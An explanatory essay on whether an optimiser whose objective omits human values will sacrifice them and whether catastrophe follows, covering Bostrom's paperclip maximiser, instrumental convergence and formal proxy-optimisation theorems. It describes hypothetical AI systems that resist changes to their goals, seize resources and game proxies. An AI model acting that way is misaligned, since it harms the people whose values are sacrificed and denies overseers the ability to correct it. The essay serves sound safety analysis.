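# Why an optimiser whose goal omits human values may sacrifice them, and whether catastrophe follows

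## The argument and the premises a judge of it must check

One of the oldest arguments in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it, concerns a machine whose goal leaves out something people care about. On this argument, the machine has no reason to protect what was left out, so it will sacrifice it whenever doing so helps the goal even slightly. A machine with enough power over the world would make so many of these trade-offs that people would lose nearly everything they value, perhaps including their lives. This could happen even if the machine had no malice and made no factual errors.

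Many people accept that an optimiser may sacrifice human values its goal omits, but doubt that catastrophe follows. It is easier to see how the first claim could be true without the second by starting with a case in which nobody's life is at stake.

### The vocabulary, in one university department

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes a university department that wants good research, finds research quality hard to measure, and counts publications instead. At first this helps. But time is limited, and the department starts to flood journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

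An *objective*, or utility function, is a rule that scores states of the world, and a system with an objective acts to make that score as high as possible. The department's objective is its publication count. *True utility* is the score that would capture everything the people concerned care about, including the papers' originality and importance. Nobody can write that score down in full, so the department pursues a *proxy*, a simpler or imperfect objective that stands in for true utility. Originality is an *omitted attribute* because people care about it but the proxy has no term for it. An *optimiser* is any system that selects actions because they raise its objective, and its *optimisation power* is how strongly it can concentrate outcomes on those the objective scores highest.

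Suppose the department has 1,600 working hours, that writing a paper takes 160 of them, and that checking whether its result holds takes another 40. The department can publish eight checked papers or ten unchecked ones. Ten checked papers are outside its *feasible set*, the states of the world that a system can bring about with its resources and options. If only the number of papers matters, the department publishes ten unchecked ones. Time spent checking is then at its *lower bound*, the lowest level an attribute can reach, which here is zero hours.

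An *exchange rate* is how much of one attribute a system will give up for one more unit of another. The department's hours are limited, so each additional paper takes 160 hours away from checking. But an objective that counts only papers puts no limit on how much checking the department would give up for one more. Dropping every check would raise the score even if it produced only a single extra paper in ten years.

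Now let the objective also award a hundredth of a paper for each completed check. Eight checked papers score 8.08, ten unchecked papers score 10, and the checks still go. But there is now a price at which the department would keep them, namely whenever dropping a check gains it less than a hundredth of a paper. If papers and checks were all that mattered, this second objective would be a *trade-off proxy*, which includes every attribute of true utility and weighs them against each other wrongly. The bare count is a *subset proxy*, which leaves at least one attribute out. A great deal turns on the difference, because a wrong weight still gives a system some reason to hold back and a missing term gives it none. (Neth also mentions proxies that share no attribute with true utility and merely correlate with it.)

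The department's problem is an example of what economists call *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target. Machine-learning researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

### The first statements of the argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he concluded that machines can get beyond some of their designers' limitations. He then asked what happens when such a machine has slightly the wrong purpose. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months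 earlier. A machine that learns push-button war from war games may win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants.

Wiener advised making quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He limited this advice to machines that people cannot effectively interrupt, because the action is so fast and irrevocable that it is over before they have the information to step in.

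Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the case to superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, since a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom restricts the reasoning about goal change to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and says that humans may not have one. He saw a reason to give machines one, because a machine with a friendly top goal would also resist changes to it.

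In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the assumption behind the paperclips the *orthogonality thesis*: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also argued for *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals make the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. Stephen Omohundro (2008) had already argued for something close to this with a chess-playing robot, which he thought would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Without being told to gather resources, the robot will form subgoals of getting more computing power, which it needs to choose its moves, and more money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors. The money example comes from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website.

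Omohundro's chess robot has drawn scorn as well as worry, as the title of Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) shows. The complaint has some merit. A chess program that searches only over board positions has no move that buys a computer, however strong it becomes. Omohundro's argument assumes a machine that plans over the wider world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) gave a reason why a goal that nearly matches human values might be as bad as one that is far from them. He argued that human value has many dimensions, and that losing only one, such as the dislike of repeating the same experience for ever, could strip the future of almost all its worth. Whether value is that fragile is disputed, but the view has spread to popular accounts. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, even a goal that looks like a measure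 of human welfare ends badly unless it contains all human values. The entry's example is a system that maximises smiles by reconfiguring human faces.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the most compact version of the argument in a reply to Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, published there in November 2014, argued that the mythology around AI does the damage, not the algorithms (Lanier 2014). Russell considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Neth quotes this sentence as the intuition behind the formal work. Russell compared the result to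 the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for. In the department example, *n* is two (papers and checks), *k* is one (papers), and the extreme value is zero checks. Because Russell wrote "often" and "may", he did not claim that every omitted variable goes to an extreme, or that every extreme is a disaster.

Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, gave the usual popular statement of the argument, that a system will trade any amount of what its objective leaves out for a tiny gain in what the objective contains. The objective gives no weight to what it leaves out, so the system would accept any such trade. But this doesn't show that such a trade will ever be available.

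### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system optimises a fixed objective.
2. That objective omits something people need, or gives it too little weight.
3. The system can exchange that thing for more of what the objective scores.
4. Growing capability brings the damaging exchanges within reach, and nobody stops the system from making them.
5. Judged by the system's objective, sparing people is not worth what it costs.
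6. So catastrophe is likely.

The premise about a fixed objective looks like a description of ordinary engineering. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls it the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Control theorists minimise cost functions in this way, and statisticians minimise expected loss. It is less clear whether the premise describes the AI systems that companies now train, and Neth notes that treating AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial but sets the issue aside. The system need not have one simple goal, as long as at least one of its goals has no limit. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. A footnote allows the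 AI all sorts of other preferences, provided that most of them are satisfied with a few stars' worth of energy and the rest goes to the cubes.

In its weak form, the premise that the goal omits some human values needs almost no defence, since nobody has written down true utility. The argument also requires that the missing or underweighted thing be something people cannot do without, and that the system's intelligence not lead it to correct the error. Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, which would help if its goal already directed it to act on the answer.

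Exchange is the premise readers most often grant without noticing. It can fail, because people may care about an attribute that doesn't compete with anything the system is doing. If the department's members like the view from their windows, maximising the publication count won't take it away, because giving up the view frees no hours for writing papers. Neth notes more generally that a system can sometimes maximise both the proxy and true utility.

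The fourth premise combines a claim about machines with a claim about people. A more capable system has more options, and some of the new ones will be harmful. But Wiener's condition also applies here, because the factory owner with six months' worth of surplus bottles would have been fine if he had looked in the warehouse. Lanier made a related point about small assassination drones. He argued that they are dangerous because their hardware can kill, and that it matters little whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm direct them. On that view, a judge should ask what a system can reach, and who gave it that access, before asking what its objective contains.

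A system optimising a subset proxy that gives human survival no weight would give up nothing to spare people, unless living people were useful to it in some other way. With a trade-off proxy, it matters how much the system would have to give up. Bostrom observed, while discussing how to divide the benefits of superintelligence, that if these were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee everyone a very long and very good life. The same arithmetic suggests that a system that cared about people only a little might have to give up so little to keep them alive that it would do so.

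### Three conclusions, and two senses of catastrophe

People who argue about this often defend one of three conclusions and attack another. The weakest is that optimising a proxy causes *some* loss in what the proxy omits. Wiener's bottle factory illustrates it, and the first three premises are enough to support it. A much stronger conclusion is that the loss is *catastrophic*, as in his war game. This requires that the omitted thing be vital, that its lower bound be low enough to ruin people, and that the system be able to push it there. The strongest is that a catastrophic loss is *probable*. No story can establish this, however coherent. Bostrom wrote that a mistake in the goal system *could* result in the paperclip outcome, which is a claim about possibility.

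Someone who finds every premise plausible may still think catastrophe unlikely. Suppose that premises 1 to 5 together would suffice for catastrophe, and that a judge gives each one a probability of 90 per cent, given the earlier ones. The probability that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. It falls to about 17 per cent if each premise gets 70 per cent, and to about 3 per cent if each gets 50. These figures cover one system and one route to disaster, so including more systems or other routes would raise the total. Even a 3 per cent chance of human extinction would be alarming, so a judge can reject the claim that catastrophe is likely and keep most of the concern.

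The word *catastrophe* has two meanings in this literature. In the formal models, it means that true utility ends up at or below a set threshold. Neth, following Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, calls optimisation *x-costly* when lim sup *u*(*s*ₜ) ≤ *x*. This means that as the system moves through states *s*ₜ towards the highest proxy score, true utility *u* eventually stays below any level higher than *x*. The modeller can choose any *x*. A low enough value sounds terrible, but we can't infer anything about human lives from that number until someone specifies which condition of the world it represents. For example, the university department could meet the definition by filling journals with worthless papers.

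In the real world, catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Bostrom's paperclip case is plainly a catastrophe in this sense. He also described a "false utopia", a state that people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. This is also a catastrophe if the people living in it have lost the power to change it. A theorem about catastrophe in the model is evidence about catastrophe in the real world only to the extent that the model's attributes, lower bounds and feasible set resemble the real ones.

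A judge does better to start with the premise about exchange than to follow the numerical order, because mathematics can settle much of that premise if the judge grants that the system optimises and that its objective omits something. Next comes the size of the loss, and whether it amounts to a catastrophe in either sense. The judge can then ask, in order, how much error an objective can contain before the damage becomes that large, how capability affects the available trades and people's chances of stopping them, and what the system would give up by sparing people. Whether trained AI systems optimise a fixed objective at all can wait until then, because answering that requires evidence about particular machines, which is easier to weigh once it is clear how much depends on the answer. The last question is whether designers can limit optimisation, since a system that stops at "good enough"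 may never make the trades that the other premises describe.

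## Working out what an optimiser will give up

Whether a system will sacrifice something depends first on whether it can trade that thing for a higher score. An evaluator can often settle this by comparing two lists to find what they have in common.

1. List what the objective scores.
2. List what people care about.
3. Find the inputs that both lists use. The usual candidates are matter, energy, land, time, attention and tolerance of risk.
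4. For each shared input, compare what the objective gains from one more unit with what the objective loses when the system takes it.

Attention and tolerance of risk are the least obvious of these inputs. A video app uses attention that a teenager also needs for homework. A delivery firm that scores only speed uses up tolerance of risk, because faster vans make collisions a little more likely, and people in the street bear that risk whether or not they agreed to it.

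Economists call the comparison in the fourth step *marginal* because it concerns the next unit, not the total. People's intuitions about this comparison tend to be wrong, because a loss counts only if it lowers the optimiser's score, however much people lose.

### A river basin

Suppose a system controls 100 units of water a year in a river basin, and its objective is the square root of the number of units it sends to crops. The rest stays in the river, where people fish, swim and draw their drinking water. The objective has no term for the river.

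Because of the square root, each extra unit of water adds less to the score. The first unit raises it from 0 to 1, while the hundredth raises it only from 9.95 to 10. A farmer with 99 units would probably leave the last one in the river. The system takes it because doing so adds 0.05 to the score, and an empty riverbed subtracts nothing. It takes every earlier unit for the same reason, so the river runs dry.

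Returns that diminish faster wouldn't help. If the score were *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the water sent to crops, it could never reach 1, and the hundredth unit would add about one ten-thousandth. The system would still take it. Diminishing returns protect only what the objective contains. If the objective were the square root of the crops' water plus the square root of the river's, the system would send 50 units to each, because past that point the next unit adds more to the score in the river. (A much smaller weight on the river would save less water, though still some.)

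The river can also survive for reasons unrelated to its value to people. If more than 90 units would waterlog the fields, the system stops at 90. If pumping the last units uphill burns fuel that the tractors need, the system stops where the lost ploughing outweighs the extra water. The crops may also depend on the river. Suppose the insects that pollinate them need at least ten units of water left in it, and losing the insects would lower the score by 0.6 points. Sending all 100 units to the crops would then score 9.4, and sending 90 would score 9.49, so the system leaves exactly ten. If replacing the insects lowered the score by only half a point, the system would replace them and leave no water in the river.

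How many shared inputs a judge finds depends on what the system can do. If the university department could sell the lawn outside its windows to a developer and hire more staff with the money, the view would no longer be safe. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out, without endorsing or rejecting it, an argument that includes the premise that almost anything in the environment can serve as raw material for something else. If so, a judge assessing an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would find that nearly everything is a shared input. For a system that opens and closes irrigation gates, the judge would find water and perhaps some electricity.

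### A theorem about what the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) formalises this kind of reasoning in the model that Neth studies. In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute is always better. The proxy depends on only *J* of these attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and it rises whenever one of those *J* attributes rises.

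Each attribute *i* has a lower bound, *b*ᵢ, and a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a constraint function. *C* rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute brings *C* closer to its limit of zero. The system moves the world continuously from one feasible state to another and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as these limits allow.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process converges, meaning that the world settles towards a single state, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

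The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world has settled at a state *s*\* in which some omitted attribute *k* is still above its lower bound.

- Lower *k* by a small amount ε. Because *C* rises with every attribute, this reduces the bill.
- Spend the saving on an attribute *j* that the proxy does contain, raising it by a small amount δ. Because *C* is continuous, some δ is small enough to keep the new state within budget.
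- The proxy doesn't depend on *k*, so it loses nothing from the first change. It rises with *j*, so it gains from the second.

The new state is feasible and scores higher than *s*\*, so a system that maximises the proxy can't end at *s*\*. In the river basin, *k* is the river, *j* is the crops, and the theorem applies as long as any water remains in the river.

The proof does not use true utility. As Neth points out, it requires only the proxy to be strictly increasing. The theorem therefore shows where the omitted attributes end up, but not whether that outcome is bad. A second theorem, which relies on a mathematical condition called compactness, deals with how far true utility can fall. The first theorem is also about the long run, and Neth notes that it gives no information about speed, so a system that took a thousand years to empty the river would still satisfy it.

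Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with those it includes. According to Neth, this can include a proxy that merely correlates with what people care about. The theorem does not cover a proxy that includes every attribute people care about, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same framework, gives conditions under which such a proxy can still be catastrophic in the formal sense.

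Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Theorem 1 "not surprising", and the proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the result. If *C* rises with every attribute, lowering any omitted attribute frees something the system can use. That assumption settles the third step of the procedure in advance, so anyone applying the theorem to a real system should first check that it holds.

### Four attributes on one budget

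Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

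This example fits the model only if the lower bounds are zero, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute isn't negative. The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a true utility of 20. A system that maximises the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a true utility of about 14.14.

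Suppose the platform begins with a chronological feed at (3, 3, 6, 6), which is good for diversity and well-being but poor for revenue. This feed uses 90 of the 100 units of budget and has a true utility of 18. If the system treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it might take the following path.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
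|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

In the first part of this path, optimising the proxy also raises true utility, and someone who checked on the platform at the third row would find everything going well. By the last row, the platform is worse than the chronological feed it replaced. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by 1.86.

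Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a quantity called *sensitivity* that explains why true utility rises and then falls. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra true utility people get, per unit of budget, when slightly more is spent on it. In this example it equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's current level. At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so people gain when the system moves budget from diversity to revenue. When every attribute is at 5, every sensitivity is 1/10 and moving budget brings no further gain. At 7 and 1 the sensitivities are 1/14 and 1/2, so people lose seven times as much as they gain from each small amount of budget moved. Calculated with the proxy instead, diversity's sensitivity is always zero, so the proxy score doesn't show when the system has passed the best state.

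Whether people end up worse off depends on where they began. A platform that starts with 2 of everything has a true utility of 8, and the same optimisation raises it to 14.14. Neth makes this point with two features, happiness and beauty, that share a different budget (2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20). A system that maximises happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at (3, 3) but slightly better than starting at (2, 2). Beauty can't fall below zero in his example, which limits the damage.

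The model also allows worse paths than the one in the table. A system could destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, since the proxy would still go up. For part of their analysis, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming an *efficient* system, which reduces diversity or well-being only to increase revenue or engagement. An efficient system avoids this waste but still ends at the last row.

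### A model that doesn't start with a budget

A critic could object that the constraint function assumes the conflict that the model is supposed to demonstrate. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) starts from more basic assumptions. It divides the universe into regions, lets the system act separately in each, and connects the regions only through a common pool of resources. The system is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score.

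Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a *cheap lunch* if it needs some resources at the start, returns them all, and produces extra. Solar panels are their example, since they eventually generate more energy than it takes to make them. Suppose a region offers a cheap lunch that the system has enough resources to carry out alongside its other plans, and the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. They prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region, even though the system is indifferent to it.

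The Bit Universe is a worked example in which each region is a string of 0s, 1s and Xs. The system can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns it into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Its score counts the 1s everywhere except in the region where the humans live. Suppose that this region reads 1011, an arrangement that may matter a lot to the humans, that the rest of the universe contains four 0s, and that the system starts with no energy. It burns all four human bits, uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s, and leaves the humans with XXXX. Whenever the rest of the universe has at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of the human bits or all but one.

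In this model, there is a conflict only if the region yields more resources than exploiting it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that the Earth easily meets this condition. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other biomass hold on the order of 100 million joules, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. They also argue that a powerful system wouldn't ignore us just because space has much more to offer. If it can gain from both places, it will exploit both, unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields.

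This is correct within their model, partly because the system can act in every region at once. A real system has limited machines and time, which are also shared inputs. Using them on Earth means not using them elsewhere, which might be a reason to leave the Earth until later. It is a reason to leave the Earth alone permanently only if the system always has something better to do.

### Why should anything go to an extreme?

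Russell's remark that omitted variables often go to extreme values isn't obviously true, and there is no reason to expect a variable chosen at random to fall rather than rise. Draining a river, for example, could increase or decrease the share of red pebbles on its bed. But the things people care about are more likely to fall, because people have usually put effort and resources into keeping them high, and an optimiser may divert those resources. If it diverts the budget of the sewage works that keeps a river clean, the river is much more likely to get dirtier than cleaner.

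A better objection is that the river ran dry because the objective rewarded sending the crops as much water as possible, so perhaps we should ask for a moderate amount instead. For example, the objective could be highest when the crops get exactly 81 units and fall by the square of any shortfall or excess. A system that can deliver 81 units would then have no use for the other 19, and no obvious reason to interfere with the rest of the basin.

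This works if the weather never changes. Suppose instead that the crops receive 71 units in dry years and 91 in wet ones, equally often. The average is exactly right, but the system misses by ten every year and pays a penalty of 100. In general, the expected score is

E[−(*w* − 81)²] = −Var(*w*) − (E[*w*] − 81)²,

where Var(*w*) is the variance, a measure of how widely the crops' water varies around its average. Once the average is on target, the system can raise its score only by reducing the variance. A dam that holds back the river's 19 units as a reserve might narrow the range to between 80 and 82, which cuts the penalty from 100 to 1. A second reservoir would cut it a little more, and so would a spare canal, and so would guards to keep the farmers away from the gates. The crops' water stays at an ordinary level while its *variance* goes to an extreme one, and the people downstream have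 lost their river anyway.

The gains shrink quickly, since everything after the dam adds less than one point in total. That would matter if the river had any weight in the objective, but it has none, so even a tiny gain is enough reason to sacrifice it, as it was with the hundredth unit of water. Giving full marks for anything between 70 and 92 units would remove the incentive, at least until a worse drought became possible. So a modest target is safer than a maximum in a predictable world. In ours, how much safer it is depends on how much uncertainty the system can still remove by using more resources.

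### Improvements that cost nothing

Another objection is that many improvements require no sacrifice. When two farmers swap fields so that each can work closer to home, both are better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to rule this out, since increasing any attribute always means giving up something else. If so, their assumptions already contain the conclusion that gains cause losses.

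The objection is about half right. The model does allow some attributes to improve without others getting worse while some of the budget is unspent. The platform started with ten units to spare, and in the table's second row revenue and engagement rise while diversity and well-being stay the same. But the model excludes anything that changes the budget itself, such as an invention. It also excludes attributes that support each other, as health supports farm work. These are large omissions because much of real-world economic growth comes from such things.

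They don't save the river, however. Suppose that the canal to the fields loses a fifth of its water to evaporation. The system diverts 80 units, the crops receive 64, and the score is 8. Covering the canal would deliver all 80 units and raise the score to 8.94 without taking more water from the river. Gains like this tend to come first, because they are easy to make and nobody tries to prevent them. But the objective doesn't rank them above gains that drain the river. Sending the river's last 20 units down the uncovered canal would also deliver 80 units to the crops and score 8.94. The system can do both and score 10.

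Kovarik and colleagues rightly describe Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as one about "the optimal utilisation of resources". The argument applies once the system can no longer improve its objective without sacrificing something else. That could take a long time. If the system has only so many engineers, and a month of work on better canals and seeds adds more to the harvest than a month of work on draining the river, the river might last for decades. But the engineers will eventually run out of canals to cover, and draining the river would still increase the harvest.

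## Deciding whether the loss amounts to a catastrophe

An irrigation system that drains a river may deprive people of a place to swim or of their only drinking water. Its objective has no term for the river, so the same reasoning predicts an empty riverbed in both cases. Judging how bad the loss is requires looking at true utility as well as the system's objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising a proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low.

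### Theorem 2

Neth's term *x-costly* comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They call a problem *u-costly* if maximising the proxy is certain, in the long run, to bring *U*(*s*), the true utility of the state *s*, down to *u* or lower. Their definition also covers cases where the proxy score never settles but keeps returning towards its highest value. True utility must then keep returning to around *u* or lower, though it may recover in between.

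Theorem 2 is that the following two statements are either both true or both false.

- For every *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- Take any *u*, any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with those it contains, and any omitted attribute *k*. There is then a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever *k*'s lower bound *b*ₖ is below *B*.

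A set of points is *compact* if it fits inside some large enough box and includes its own edge. A disc with its rim is compact, but the northern half of an endless flat map is not, because you could walk north for ever without leaving it. In the theorem, the points are states of the world, and the set contains every state that is within budget and at least as good as *u*. Compactness means that no attribute can rise or fall for ever while the state stays in that set. To check this, we ignore the lower bounds and ask whether affordable gains elsewhere could make up for any fall in an attribute, however large. If the set is compact, an attribute can fall so far that no affordable gain elsewhere makes up for it.

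Neth's example with happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) meets this condition. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, because 2 to the power 4.32 is about 20. If true utility must be at least 0, neither can fall below about −4.32, so every acceptable state fits in a small square. Lowering *u* makes the square larger, but it remains finite.

The proof is easiest to follow with *u* = 0 and a proxy that counts only happiness.

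1. Collect every affordable state whose true utility is at least 0, ignoring beauty's lower bound.
2. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Here it is roughly (4.32, −4.32).
3. From that state, lower beauty slightly and spend the saving on happiness, as in the proof of Theorem 1. If beauty's lower bound leaves room for this, the new state is affordable and has a higher proxy score than anything in the set.
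4. A system that pushes the proxy towards its maximum will eventually score higher than every state in the set. From then on it is in states that are affordable but outside the set, so their true utility is below 0.

*B* is therefore about −4.32. Guaranteeing a true utility of −100 or worse requires a lower bound on beauty of about −104.32.

| Lowest level beauty can reach | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
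|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the second row and the last, the system gives up 100 units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. This trade is the clearest example of the popular version of the argument, but it happens only if beauty can fall that far.

For any loss, however large, the theorem guarantees that some lower bound would produce it. It doesn't follow that the lower bounds in our world are that low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a sufficiently low bound as one of their two key criteria, but they also write that the system's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true only if the bound can be arbitrarily low.

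The paper counts its content recommender example among the cases that meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss in that example is limited. The recommender's budget is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up users' attention instead of freeing it. The system therefore stops at zero diversity however low the bound is, and true utility falls no further than 14.14.

If the set isn't compact, the theorem no longer guarantees unlimited losses from every proxy, and in some worlds a proxy can even make people better off. In Neth's example, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Each unit of *x* the system gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much to people. If *x* can fall to −100, *y* rises to 105 and true utility to 110, and the further *x* can fall, the better off people are. Other proxies in the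 same world can still be ruinous. If the proxy counted only *x*, and *y* could fall to −100, true utility would end at −95.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also list conditions that together are enough to make the set compact. As an attribute rises, the benefit it brings people per extra unit of budget must keep shrinking towards zero. One more unit of any attribute must always use at least some fixed amount of budget. True utility and the constraint must also be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, so that the value of beauty, for example, doesn't depend on how happy people are. Diminishing returns are common, but separate terms are harder to find in real life. A good meal is worth more to someone who has water to drink with it.

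### Neth's objections

Neth first objects that the theorem doesn't show that optimising a proxy makes anyone worse off. In his example, the system ends at a total of about 4.25. People who began at (3, 3), a total of 6, are worse off, while people who began at (2, 2), a total of 4, are better off. The set is compact in both cases, so compactness can't explain why one is harmful and the other helpful. Neth credits the lower bound with preventing a worse outcome.

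A variant of his example makes the point more clearly. The budget becomes 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility becomes *x* + 2*y*, both lower bounds stay at zero, and the proxy omits *x*. The feasible set is still compact, but a given level of *x* uses eight times as much of the budget as the same level of *y* and adds half as much utility. The best feasible state has *x* = 0, and a system that ignores *x* chooses that state.

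Neth's other objection is that the theorem excludes too much. Suppose that true utility never falls below some level *m*. Then when *u* = *m*, the set that needs to be compact is the set of all feasible states. That set is unbounded, and therefore not compact, because lowering an attribute always keeps a state feasible. So the theorem's condition fails for any true utility with a lower bound. Neth thinks this restriction is implausible, since proxies can surely fail people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

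To illustrate, he feeds the total *x* + *y* into the *sigmoid* function, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 6 becomes 0.998 and 4.25 becomes 0.986. The states keep the same order, the system still ends in the same corner, and people who started at (3, 3) are still worse off, but the theorem no longer applies.

So anyone who thinks nothing could be worse than human extinction has a true utility with a floor. Theorem 2 then can't be used to show that a proxy leads to extinction, the outcome that most people who cite the argument worry about. (Those who think some futures would be worse than extinction may still have a floor, only a lower one.) The case for expecting extinction has to rest on something other than the phrase "arbitrarily low utility", though this doesn't make extinction less likely.

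### Two conditions that do better

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that work whether or not true utility has a floor. The weaker one, which he calls *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is as high as possible, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. So if Minimal Balance holds, a system maximising the proxy can't end in the best state for people.

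He argues for Minimal Balance by imagining the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed pot of money, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good settlement is unlikely to leave all the unrepresented people with the minimum. That seems right for most lists of things people care about, though the variant with the expensive *x* is an exception.

In the happiness and beauty example, the best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a total of 6.64. Beauty is well above zero there, so Minimal Balance holds, and the system's total of 4.25 falls short of the best. But it falls equally short for people who began at (2, 2), who gained overall. Actual policies generally fall short of the best possible world, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that the outcome is a catastrophe.

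*Actual Balance* instead compares the outcome with the present. It requires that some omitted attribute *k* is above its lower bound in the starting state *s*₀, and that *U*(*s*₀) > *U*(*s*) for every feasible state *s* in which *k* is at its lower bound. In other words, completely losing at least one attribute the proxy omits would make things worse than they are now, whatever people gained in exchange. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

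Actual Balance sorts the two starting points correctly. The best feasible state without beauty has a total of 4.25. This is less than the total of 6 at (3, 3), so the condition holds there, but more than the total of 4 at (2, 2), so it fails there. The lower bound on beauty still matters. If beauty could never fall below 2, the system would end at (4, 2), whose total is also 6. Actual Balance would then correctly fail at (3, 3), because people would end up exactly as well off as they began.

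Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The present state is better than any state with *k* at its lower bound, and the best state is at least as good as the present one, so the best state can't have *k* at its lower bound.

The conditions also differ in how much a judge has to know about true utility. Compactness requires knowing how far apart outcomes are in utility, because changing the units doesn't affect whether it holds, but compressing the scale with a function like the sigmoid can. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

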